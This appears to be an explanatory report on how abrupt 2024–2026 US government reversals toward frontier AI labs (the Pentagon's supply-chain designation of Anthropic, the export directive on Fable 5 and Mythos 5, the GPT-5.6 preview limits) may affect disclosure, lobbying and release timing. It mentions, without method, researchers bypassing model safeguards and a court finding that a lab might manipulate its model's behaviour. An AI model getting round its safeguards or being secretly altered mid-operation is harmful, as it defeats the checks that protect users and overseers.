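# How Abrupt Government Policy Reversals Affect Secrecy, Lobbying and Release Timing at Frontier AI Labs

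## What an abrupt policy reversal is, and where AI companies have met one

Frontier AI labs are the companies that build the most capable general AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Governments regulate these companies, test their models and buy from them. Several times since 2024, governments have reversed their policies toward these companies at very short notice. In the best-known case, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off foreign nationals from two models, one of which had gone on general sale three days earlier. Industry observers disagree about whether these reversals lead labs to publish less, spend more on politics or release models later.

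An abrupt policy reversal is a government decision that contradicts the government's recent stated policy and takes effect with little or no notice. This definition excludes a reversal made over eighteen months of hearings, which gives firms time to plan, and a sudden raid on a company under a law the government has enforced for years, which does not change policy.

### Reversals, strict rules and uncertainty

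In ordinary American rule-making, an agency publishes a draft, takes comments, issues a final version and then usually waits at least 30 days before applying it, so firms see the rule coming and can argue against it. Some powers let a department skip these steps and change a firm's position in an afternoon. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes one such power, which lets the Commerce Department privately "inform" a single company, in a letter the government does not publish, that it needs an export licence for certain activities. Officials have sent such letters fairly regularly to exporters of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

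Strict rules differ from abrupt reversals. The European Union's AI Act lets its AI Office demand documents from makers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, stresses that these powers rest on a published statute. A lab can read the articles, estimate the cost and account for it in a launch plan.

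Policy uncertainty means that firms cannot predict which rules will apply to them, however strict or mild those rules turn out to be. As a hypothetical example, suppose one government delays every launch by 30 days, while another delays one launch in ten by 300 days and the rest not at all. The average delay is 30 days in both cases, but only a lab under the first government knows in advance how long its launch will be delayed.

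Uncertainty does not need a reversal. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order that sought to override state AI laws, and the law firm Lathrop GPM advised clients that laws such as Colorado's and California's would stay enforceable until courts ruled or Congress acted. Companies had to prepare for two outcomes even though nobody had gone back on anything. Nor does every reversal add uncertainty, since a government may scrap a rule that few people expected to survive. (Officials' freedom to decide case by case, without published criteria, is something else again, though it often turns up in the same episodes.)

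### Reversals in 2024 and 2025

Some reversals tighten the rules and others loosen them. They also differ in how much notice firms get, whether they apply to one firm or all, what reasons officials give, and whether they can force firms to withdraw a product already on sale.

| Event | Direction | Notice | Scope | Official reason | Products already in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India's permission rule, March 2024 | Tighter, then looser | None | Large platforms | Unreliable models | Unclear |
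| End of Biden's AI order, January 2025 | Looser | None on the day; an election promise before it | All US developers of very large models | Barriers to innovation | Unaffected |
| End of the diffusion rule, May 2025 | Looser | Two days before firms had to comply | Exporters of advanced chips and model weights | Burden on companies | Unaffected |
| Supply chain designation, February–March 2026 | Tighter | A three-day ultimatum | Anthropic | Risk that the firm would tamper with its models | Removal from military systems within 180 days |

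India's reversal was the shortest. In April 2023 the government told parliament that it had no plans to regulate the growth of AI. On 1 March 2024, after a public row over what Google's Gemini chatbot had written about Prime Minister Narendra Modi, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued an advisory telling platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users any model that was still under test or unreliable. Platforms also had to report on their compliance within 15 days. Three days later a minister said on social media that start-ups were exempt, and on 15 March the ministry issued a new advisory without the permission requirement. Lawyers doubted that the first version was legally binding. The episode probably moved few launch dates because it lasted only two weeks, but companies learned that the government could introduce a permission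 rule suddenly.

The two American reversals of 2025 went in the opposite direction. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 had required developers of very large models to report their training plans and safety test results to the federal government. Trump revoked it on the first day of his second term and, as Lathrop GPM recounts, issued an order promoting American leadership in AI three days later. The revocation took legal effect at once, but it was much less abrupt in practice because his party's 2024 platform had promised it. It ended the duty to report to the government and did not change what labs were free to publish.

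The diffusion rule was one of the Biden administration's last acts. It would have limited exports of advanced AI chips country by country, and required licences to export the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most capable closed models. Firms had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, saying the rule "would have stifled American innovation". Few of the companies that had spent four months preparing complained, although much of their work was wasted.

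Even a loosening of policy shapes what the companies it favours expect next. Just Security compares the department's reasoning of May 2025 with the order to Anthropic thirteen months later and finds "a remarkable contrast". The same order would have been much less surprising, though just as strict, if the department had spent that year warning labs about controls on their models.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

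The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic is the best documented of these cases because it went to court. According to the undisputed facts in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The terms for military use always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Under those terms, the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

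On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which would have treated the company as essential to national security and compelled it to supply the models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The four-page memorandum giving the government's reasons is dated 2 March, three days later.

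By law, a supply chain risk is the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The same US District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) noted in an earlier ruling, in March, that the government had never before labeled a domestic company a supply chain risk.

The department reversed itself when it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. It had cleared the company for secret work with both restrictions in place, and its own records identified no supply chain risk from Anthropic before 2 March. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael was still writing to Amodei about a contract that "we are very close here". Hegseth wrote that "our position has never wavered", and he had a point about the contract terms, because Michael's memorandum of 9 January had already required an "any lawful use" clause in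 every AI contract the department signed, and Anthropic knew what the department wanted.

The two sides explain the change differently. Michael argued in his memorandum that Anthropic could disable or alter a model in the middle of a military operation, and that the company's insistence on its own terms and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" had made the danger unacceptable. Anthropic answered that it cannot access a model once the military has installed it, and that the government was punishing the company for its opinions.

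Judges have accepted both accounts, because Hegseth acted under two laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under one of them, ruling that it was retaliation for protected speech and that the statute did not allow it. She also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, found no such risk in "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

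The Pentagon may keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work, but contractors may use it for everything else. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse (2026) judged a rehearing likely in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*

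The rest of the administration was inconsistent too. In April, while the Pentagon defended the designation in court, White House officials were discussing with Amodei how to work together on Mythos, Anthropic's new model. RUSI reports that in June Trump said Anthropic was no longer a national security threat. In early September, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) described an administration "not entirely aligned" on the company. A lab in this position has to guess what each official wants and which of them will prevail.

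Whether and how quickly a model can be recalled depends on where it runs. In this case, the military held fixed copies of Claude that Anthropic could not switch off, so the department had to remove them itself and allowed 180 days for the work. Most customers use a model through servers its maker controls, where withdrawing it takes hours, but nobody can recall a model once the public has downloaded its weights.

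### Three possible responses, and how to observe them

A lab that fears another policy reversal might disclose less. The main evidence is the system card, the document a lab publishes with a model to describe its abilities, risks and safety tests. An observer can check whether the card came out on launch day, whether it omits tests that the previous card included, and how long the lab took to report an incident. Page counts are a poor guide because a lab can pad a card.

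Disclosure to the public is also different from disclosure only to a government or chosen partners. The usual government recipients are the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), both of which test models. If a lab moves its worst findings from the system card to a confidential briefing, the public learns less even though the lab discloses as much as before.

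An AI company might also respond to a reversal by spending more on politics. American companies that lobby must file spending reports every quarter, and political action committees report their donors to the Federal Election Commission. These figures are public but easy to misread. They leave out a chief executive's phone call to a cabinet secretary and gifts to groups that need not name their donors. They also rise for reasons unrelated to reversals, such as an election year, a pending bill or growth in the company's wealth.

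A lab might also respond to a reversal by releasing a model later. Three dates matter: when the lab finishes training the model, when the first outsiders get access, and when any customer can use it, known as general availability. The gap between the second and third is usually public. The first date often isn't, and a lab may use a model in its own work for months before anyone outside hears of it. A staggered release, which starts with a small approved group, is weak evidence by itself that a lab is reacting to government policy. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, as RUSI points out, when no government was threatening to take it off the market.

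These measures mean little without comparing a lab's conduct before and after a reversal, or comparing labs that the reversal affected with labs that it didn't. Neither comparison cleanly isolates the reversal's effect, because there are only a handful of frontier labs and they all watched the same events in the same months.

### Why an incentive can change while behaviour does not

Suppose that publishing an awkward test result brings a lab 10 units of benefit, in trust and customers, and that a government crackdown would do it 100 units of harm. The lab gains by publishing as long as the chance that the result provokes a crackdown stays below 10%. If a policy reversal raises that chance from 2% to 8%, the expected gain falls from 8 to 2, but the lab still publishes, so someone counting system cards would see no change. If the chance later reaches 11%, the lab stops publishing, and the observer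 may attribute this to whatever happened that week and overlook the reversal.

A reversal's effects may also be hidden when something else keeps a lab's behaviour unchanged. In the California case, the government argued that its actions had done little harm, since Anthropic "continues to speak freely", its valuation had risen and its federal contracts were intact. The US District Court for the Northern District of California replied that the company's position reflected the injunction that had suspended those actions since March. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the harm would return if the injunction ended. The company expected to lose between half and all of its defence-related revenue. Competition or a legal duty to publish can also hide a reversal's effects. A lab will probably also go ahead with a launch it has prepared for six months, and any caution will show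 up in the next one.

First Amendment law asks whether the government's action would "chill a person of ordinary firmness". Because this test concerns the incentive to stay silent, a company can win without having spoken any less, as Anthropic did.

The firms that change course may be ones the government did not punish. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted it with worries about the designation, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process, and 38 people who work in AI warned of a chilling effect on professional debate. These statements are decent evidence that firms' incentives changed, but weaker evidence of how much, because they came in briefs supporting Anthropic's case, filed by people and groups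 who wanted the court to see a large effect.

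## The 2026 US restrictions on new Anthropic and OpenAI models

The Pentagon dispute was about what the military could do with models it was already using. In June 2026 other parts of the US government began to decide who could use new models, first Anthropic's and then OpenAI's. The events behind most of the later argument about secrecy, lobbying and release dates took place in just over five weeks, between an executive order on 2 June and the general launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on 9 July.

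### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump presented Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), as a continuation of his deregulation. "We refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", he wrote in its opening lines. Section 3 gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities", roughly how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Within the same 60 days, the agencies had to work with developers to design a voluntary framework under which a lab could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help officials select "trusted partners" who would get the model early.

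The 30-day period comes before the lab gives the model to its trusted partners, so a lab that used the full period and then ran a stage for partners would keep ordinary customers waiting for more than a month. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30 day government access*, but Trump abandoned it in May. The order also contains no criteria for choosing the partners, according to A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, so a company that wanted early access could not tell what would qualify it.

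In section 3(c), Trump disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, which could reassure labs somewhat. But the clause only prevents officials from reading a licensing power into section 3. They keep the powers that other laws already give them, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### The launch and the directive

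Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards, particularly against use in hacking. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme that gives cyber defenders early access to its strongest models.

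The US government had access to Fable 5 before its launch. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that US officials, UK AISI, outside firms and its own staff had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the model's safeguards. The company had also warned at launch that probably no developer could make safeguards that withstand every attempt to bypass them. Anthropic mentions no objection from any agency before 9 June.

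At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive from the Commerce Department. It barred all foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models. The company had ninety minutes to comply, according to the *Complaint* (2026) that the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed when it sued the government for records of these events. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

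The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The seriousness of the bypass is disputed. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company reviewed a report that it believed had prompted the directive and concluded that other models already on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things. It called the affair a misunderstanding and said that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

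Less is publicly known about the government's side, partly because the department sent its reasons in a private letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that the hacking abilities reported in the press gave the department's finding of risk a factual basis. It also describes officials as using the tools they had against what they saw as a significant threat. Outsiders cannot settle the technical question because nearly all the detail comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial reason to play the finding down.

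The parties also had no agreed scale for rating how serious a bypass was, so the same finding could look like a routine bug to Anthropic and an emergency to the Commerce Department, even if both were sincere. Anthropic conceded afterwards that the industry has no such scale, and that governments therefore have no standard for when to act. It has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

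The directive was still an abrupt reversal. A lab planning a launch would have taken the order of 2 June as a sign that the government did not intend to license models, but ten days later one lab needed a licence by the end of the evening. A lawyer can reconcile the directive with the order, because section 3(c) limits only section 3. Within a week, Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" made through interventions in individual companies without clear rules.

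In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic repeated that officials should be able to block unsafe models, as long as the process is transparent, set out in statute and grounded in technical facts. It objected to how the department had used its power.

### How a private letter took two models off the market

The directive was an "is-informed" letter, like those the Commerce Department had been sending to chip exporters. Mayer Brown found two legal grounds in the letter to Anthropic. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets the department require a licence where it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

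Export law also covers transfers of technology within the United States. When a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national in its California office, the law generally treats the release as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export"). The department could therefore bar some of Anthropic's own engineers from using a model they had helped to build.

Mayer Brown considered much of this new. The department appeared to be treating a model itself as controlled technology for the first time, since even the diffusion rule had covered the weights of models and not the models themselves. The letter also covered every foreign person, while the military-intelligence regulation names particular countries.

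The biggest departure concerned remote access. Anthropic's customers use its models through servers and never receive a copy. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security had told companies that such use of software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The opinions were still on the bureau's website at the end of June. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over remote access. Mayer Brown took the bill as a sign that legislators thought the bureau lacked that power.

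For a lab planning a launch, the advisory opinions matter most. A careful company could have concluded from them that it would stay outside export law as long as it kept the weights on its own servers. After 12 June it could no longer rely on that, although the bureau had not withdrawn the opinions. According to Mayer Brown, on a broad reading of the letter, any firm that sells AI services online to foreigners, or employs foreigners to maintain them, might need licences. On a narrower reading, the department was only trying to contain the hacking abilities of two models. The government could have settled the matter by publishing a technical threshold in its list of controlled items.

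Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. The company regained access when the department lifted the controls on 30 June, but that decision did not settle whether the department has the authority to impose such controls again.

### The partial return and the lifting

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had signed the first letter, signed a second that exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The partners were US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The exemption did not cover Fable 5, which remained unavailable.

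So the model with fewer safeguards came back first. This makes sense if officials cared more about who used a model than about what its safeguards blocked, because they can check a short list of organisations but not the public. It also suggests that the department had changed what it was controlling. The first letter distinguished Americans from foreigners, while the second distinguished approved organisations from everyone else, including most Americans.

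Four days later, Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, which had lasted 18 days. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the department had by then reviewed the national security concerns. Fable 5's customers had to wait until the next day, 1 July, for access. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter, which it said stopped the reported bypass in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models.

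Anthropic reported that researchers at CAISI, which is part of the same Commerce Department, had tested the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, the department's own specialists thought well of safeguards that the department had treated as inadequate, which bears on whether the directive was necessary. But the claim comes from Anthropic, in a post announcing a settlement it was pleased with.

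These talks also affected foreign governments, which had no part in them. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost it within days. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) expected allies and companies to welcome the lifting of the controls, but argued that the policy swings were harmful to security and bad for investors. It added that Washington was now regulating powerful AI "in a way that it previously indicated it wouldn't".

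### The GPT-5.6 preview

The government approached OpenAI before the launch of GPT-5.6 and used no formal order. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reported that two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had asked the company to offer the model only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. According to Axios, the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed the model with Lutnick the day before. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had "tested and approved" it.

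OpenAI had some warning of the restrictions. It had been previewing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month, and Altman had held meetings at the White House in early June. The company thought it might have to stagger the launch. It did not expect officials to approve each customer and limit the number to around 20, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*. The customer preview opened on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic. The limit applied to the flagship version, Sol, and to the two cheaper ones, Terra and Luna.

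OpenAI was open about its reluctance. Altman told employees in a memo that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model". *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that OpenAI limited the preview at the government's request, and that such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders. OpenAI said it agreed because this was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks".

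OpenAI's post differs from the press reports on whether the government approved the partners. Axios wrote that it had, but OpenAI wrote only that their participation "has been shared with the government", which could mean only that it sent officials a list. OpenAI also wrote that it chose a phased release because of the jump in capability and because tests cannot capture every way people may use a model. It might well have staged the launch without any government request, though presumably with more than 20 customers, so it is hard to say how much of the delay the government caused.

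Officials explained the intervention only through an anonymous source, who told Axios that they had acted because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, not because the administration had suddenly become stricter. "This is what's happening with models of that caliber," the source said. OpenAI gave a milder assessment, saying that Sol was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at carrying out complete attacks, and that the model fell short of the "critical" level in the company's risk framework.

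If the source was right, officials were treating the two companies alike, which would be evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic was being punished for its dispute with the Pentagon. But neither lab could have looked up the standard in June, because the executive order gave the NSA and other agencies until August to decide which models were capable enough to be covered.

CAISI continued testing GPT-5.6 during the preview, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the release. OpenAI announced the launch that night, and the three versions became generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Altman had hoped the gap would be a "couple of weeks".

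### "No such permission is required or granted"

The White House denied that OpenAI had needed its permission to release GPT 5.6. "No such permission is required or granted," an official said in a statement added to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*. The official said that decisions on the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies" and that any tests or meetings with government experts are voluntary, citing the 2 June order and its ban on mandatory licensing.

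This is probably legally accurate for OpenAI. The company, the press and the White House all describe a request, which OpenAI could have refused. It would not have been accurate for Anthropic between 12 and 30 June, when it needed a licence and faced legal penalties without one.

OpenAI may not have been entirely free to refuse the request. When it arrived, a competitor's main product was off the market on the government's orders, and Altman was dealing with the cabinet secretary who had signed them. By refusing, OpenAI would have risked receiving a similar order. But Axios reported that the company had been working with the administration on the launch since before the directive to Anthropic, so fear of the same treatment cannot explain all of its cooperation.

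Critics on the right and the left concluded that the "voluntary" arrangement was voluntary more on paper than in practice. *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation on the day the preview opened, recalls its writer's warning when Trump signed the order that it would create an approval regime in all but name, and says the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 proved that warning right. The left-leaning Center for American Progress reached the same view in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

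### Who chose the trusted partners

In mid-July the dispute shifted from launch dates to who could use the models. CNBC reported on 17 July, citing two people familiar with the matter, that officials were now dictating which organisations could use Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models. Until then the labs had chosen the users themselves, Anthropic through Glasswing and OpenAI through a similar programme called Daybreak. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), which relayed the CNBC report, said that both lists now needed the government's approval. The White House again said that taking part was voluntary.

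Officials appear to have sent the approvals to AI labs mostly by email, rather than through GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the White House launched on 14 July. Constantin connected the approvals with GOLD EAGLE, but the order of 2 June treats the clearinghouse and the choice of trusted partners as separate tasks. In the Protect Democracy lawsuit, the government had to list the documents it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes that list, which includes 28 records dated from 25 June to 17 September. They are emails and one Commerce Department letter, telling AI labs which trusted partners officials had cleared for pre-release access to a covered model.

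The government's descriptions are better evidence than anonymous sources because it wrote them itself, for a case it was defending. They support CNBC's account that officials were clearing the partners. They also show that the practice, which began in response to an emergency, continued for eleven weeks after the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic.

The descriptions are also consistent with the White House's account that the names came from confidential customer lists submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director. The labs therefore probably proposed partners and officials approved them, which is close to the joint selection provided for in the 2 June order. We don't know whether officials ever rejected a name, and whether the process can fairly be called "voluntary" depends heavily on that.

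### The framework nobody has published

The agencies finished the voluntary framework on time. A White House official confirmed this to reporters on 3 August but did not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House planned to discuss the framework with industry the next day. An official acknowledged that the document was unclassified but told Axios "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

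*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft of the framework. The legal blog Data Privacy and Security Insider reported that the three had jointly submitted edits. The thresholds that determine which models the framework covers are classified, so smaller developers and businesses deciding whether to build on a new model had only the 2 June order to guide them.

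The government may have been withholding other information at the same time. On 26 June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the heads of the two White House offices about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing the results of its tests on frontier models. Senator Budd's office (2026) released the letter, which shows that he took the reports seriously but does not confirm them.

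In early September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to release the framework, according to Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. Protect Democracy had also pressed for disclosure, suing four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that an administration with a record of retaliating against AI companies should not expect the public to trust it blindly.

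The lawsuit has produced little. In mid-September the government handed over 132 pages. The AI critic Marcus (2026), who published the first of them, wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly". A month later, Conner (2026) still could not establish in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers, who has been able to read it, or whether it prevents labs from sharing models with foreign governments.

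The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that on 30 October the administration refused to release any of the 30 records it had found in response to a narrower request, despite a September agreement with the group. One of the records is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. When the group asked for the legal authority behind the framework, the government identified a draft executive order of 24 May, which contains discussion with government lawyers, and withheld that too.

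In refusing to release the framework, the government cited the national security exemption, among others, claiming that disclosure could cause "grave damage". That exemption applies only to properly classified information, and in August a White House official had described the framework as unclassified. Officials may have classified it since. When Bot Mutiny reported the refusal on 6 November, the White House had still not published the framework, and the site had found no court ruling on whether it must.

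## The view that reversals punish candour

The government has not disclosed its framework for frontier models. Critics of the June directive worried that labs would become secretive too. If a company can lose a new model days after admitting that its safeguards are imperfect, other companies may admit less.

On this view, labs know more about the dangers of their models than officials do, and the government may intervene when a lab discloses a danger. An intervention without clear criteria is damaging because the lab cannot predict what will provoke it or what will end it. A lab that wants to avoid this damage therefore discloses less.

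Few people doubt that labs know more than outsiders about new models, since their staff use them well before outsiders see them. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes research fellows Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who warn that labs have often not applied safeguards to models they use internally. In November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most capable internal models. The public learned of these doubts because insiders talked to reporters. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), more than two dozen people familiar with the debates had spoken to Axios.

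The harm from unclear criteria was plain in June. On the day of the directive, the administration first demanded that Anthropic fix the bypass or withdraw the models. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the company had received no earlier sign that officials saw a national security threat. Security experts thought a fix would take weeks and might not prevent new bypasses, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026).

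Published criteria would let a lab tell which findings might lead to the loss of a model, and it would have little reason to hide the others. Without criteria, even a minor finding carries some risk. The bypass that Amazon's researchers reported may well have been minor. Anthropic said that even its small Haiku 4.5 model could produce the only attack demonstration in their report. Fortune (2026) reported that the security expert Katie Moussouris wrote that nobody could meaningfully fix the problem and that trying would only make the model worse at defence.

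### Did Anthropic's warnings backfire?

Most writers on this theme in June made only part of the argument. Arel (2026), in *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export controls*, made nearly all of it. Arel wrote that, on one interpretation, Anthropic "is being punished because it tried to alert the government" to the dangers of its models. Arel also feared that American developers would slow down because nobody had told them what they could release, or even use internally. But the remark about punishment is in a footnote, and Arel labelled the post low-confidence.

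Stan (2026) put the point more strongly in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*, writing that no company had seen its warnings "turned against it quite so brutally". The article describes six months in which Anthropic's chief executive published a 19,000-word essay on the risks of AI, and the company withheld its most powerful model, called for a coordinated slowdown and then lost its flagship products. This sequence fits the claim that the warnings backfired, but it doesn't show that they caused the loss.

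Some people used the company's warnings against it. The investor David Sacks wrote that "Anthropic itself widely promoted the idea that Mythos was a cyberweapon", and argued that the company could therefore hardly call a hole in the safeguards around it unserious. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reproduced the post on his blog thezvi, took Sacks to be speaking for the administration. Gyges (2026) went further in *Did Anthropic Ask For This?*, writing, "I think Anthropic directly asked for this to happen." A few days before the directive, Amodei had published an essay proposing that the government be able to block a model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks.

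Sacks and Gyges criticised public warnings and policy proposals, not test results. A lab that acted on their criticism would tone down its chief executive's essays and could leave its system cards unchanged. Test results matter more for safety, because anyone can write an essay about regulation, but often only the lab can report how its model behaved in a test.

Others denied that officials were reacting to Anthropic's words. Mowshowitz thought the directive was terrible policy, but he called it crazy to read the directive as a response to Anthropic saying its models were dangerous, when the models really were dangerous. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* noted that Anthropic had judged the version without safeguards too risky for public release. If users could easily get around the safeguards, the newsletter argued, a risk that large could prompt a government to intervene in other technologies.

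Officials' decision to restrict GPT-5.6 two weeks later supports this reading, because OpenAI described the model in milder terms than Anthropic had used for Mythos.

### When disclosure pays

Suppose a lab has an awkward test result and must decide whether to publish it. Publishing brings a benefit g, in customers' trust, easier hiring and outside help with the flaw, but the government may respond by intervening, with probability p1, which causes the lab a loss L. If the lab says nothing, the government may still intervene for some other reason, with probability p0. Someone may also discover what the lab hid, with probability q, which causes it a further harm M, such as lost trust, lawsuits or rougher treatment from officials.

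On average, publishing is worth g − p1L to the lab and silence is worth −p0L − qM. Publishing is the better choice when the first amount exceeds the second, which rearranges to:

g + qM > (p1 − p0)L

With the invented values g = 5, q = 0.3, M = 40 and L = 100, the left side is 5 + 12 = 17. If publishing adds 0.10 to the chance of intervention, the right side is 10 and the lab publishes. If it adds 0.25, the right side is 25 and the lab keeps quiet. The two sides are equal at 0.17, so the lab keeps quiet when publishing adds more than that.

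An abrupt reversal can push a lab past that point by raising either the added chance or L. If labs see a competitor lose its main product overnight and revise L from 100 to 200, the expected loss from an added chance of 0.10 rises from 10 to 20. They then stop publishing, even though disclosure is no more likely to provoke anyone than before.

But a reversal can frighten a lab without making it more secretive. Say officials become quicker to act against everybody, so that p1 rises from 0.12 to 0.30 and p0 from 0.02 to 0.20. The lab is much worse off, but the difference is still 0.10, so hiding the result protects it no better than before. People who argue that reversals punish candour therefore need to show that disclosure now adds more to the risk of intervention, or that interventions have become more damaging, and not just that the government has become less predictable.

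The benefit g depends a good deal on what the lab discloses. *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, from the business newsletter Stratechery, sympathises with cynics who regard Anthropic's warnings as scare-mongering for marketing. If the cynics are even partly right, a dramatic warning benefits a lab more than a table of failed tests does, and a nervous lab might keep issuing warnings but stop publishing the table. The inequality also leaves out the public's interest. A lab can benefit from hiding a result that hospitals or power companies badly need to know.

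### Four ways to keep quiet

A lab could disclose less by making its system cards vaguer. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic reported in the Fable 5 card that UK AISI had achieved a substantial bypass and was making progress towards a universal one, meaning a single method that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. A more guarded company could have written that outside testers "identified areas for improvement". Readers would have had trouble noticing the omission unless UK AISI published its own account.

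A lab could also give outside testers less time or weaker access before launch. It would then have no finding to hide, because nobody would have made one. But the testers would notice and might complain in public, and criminals would be more likely to find a flaw first.

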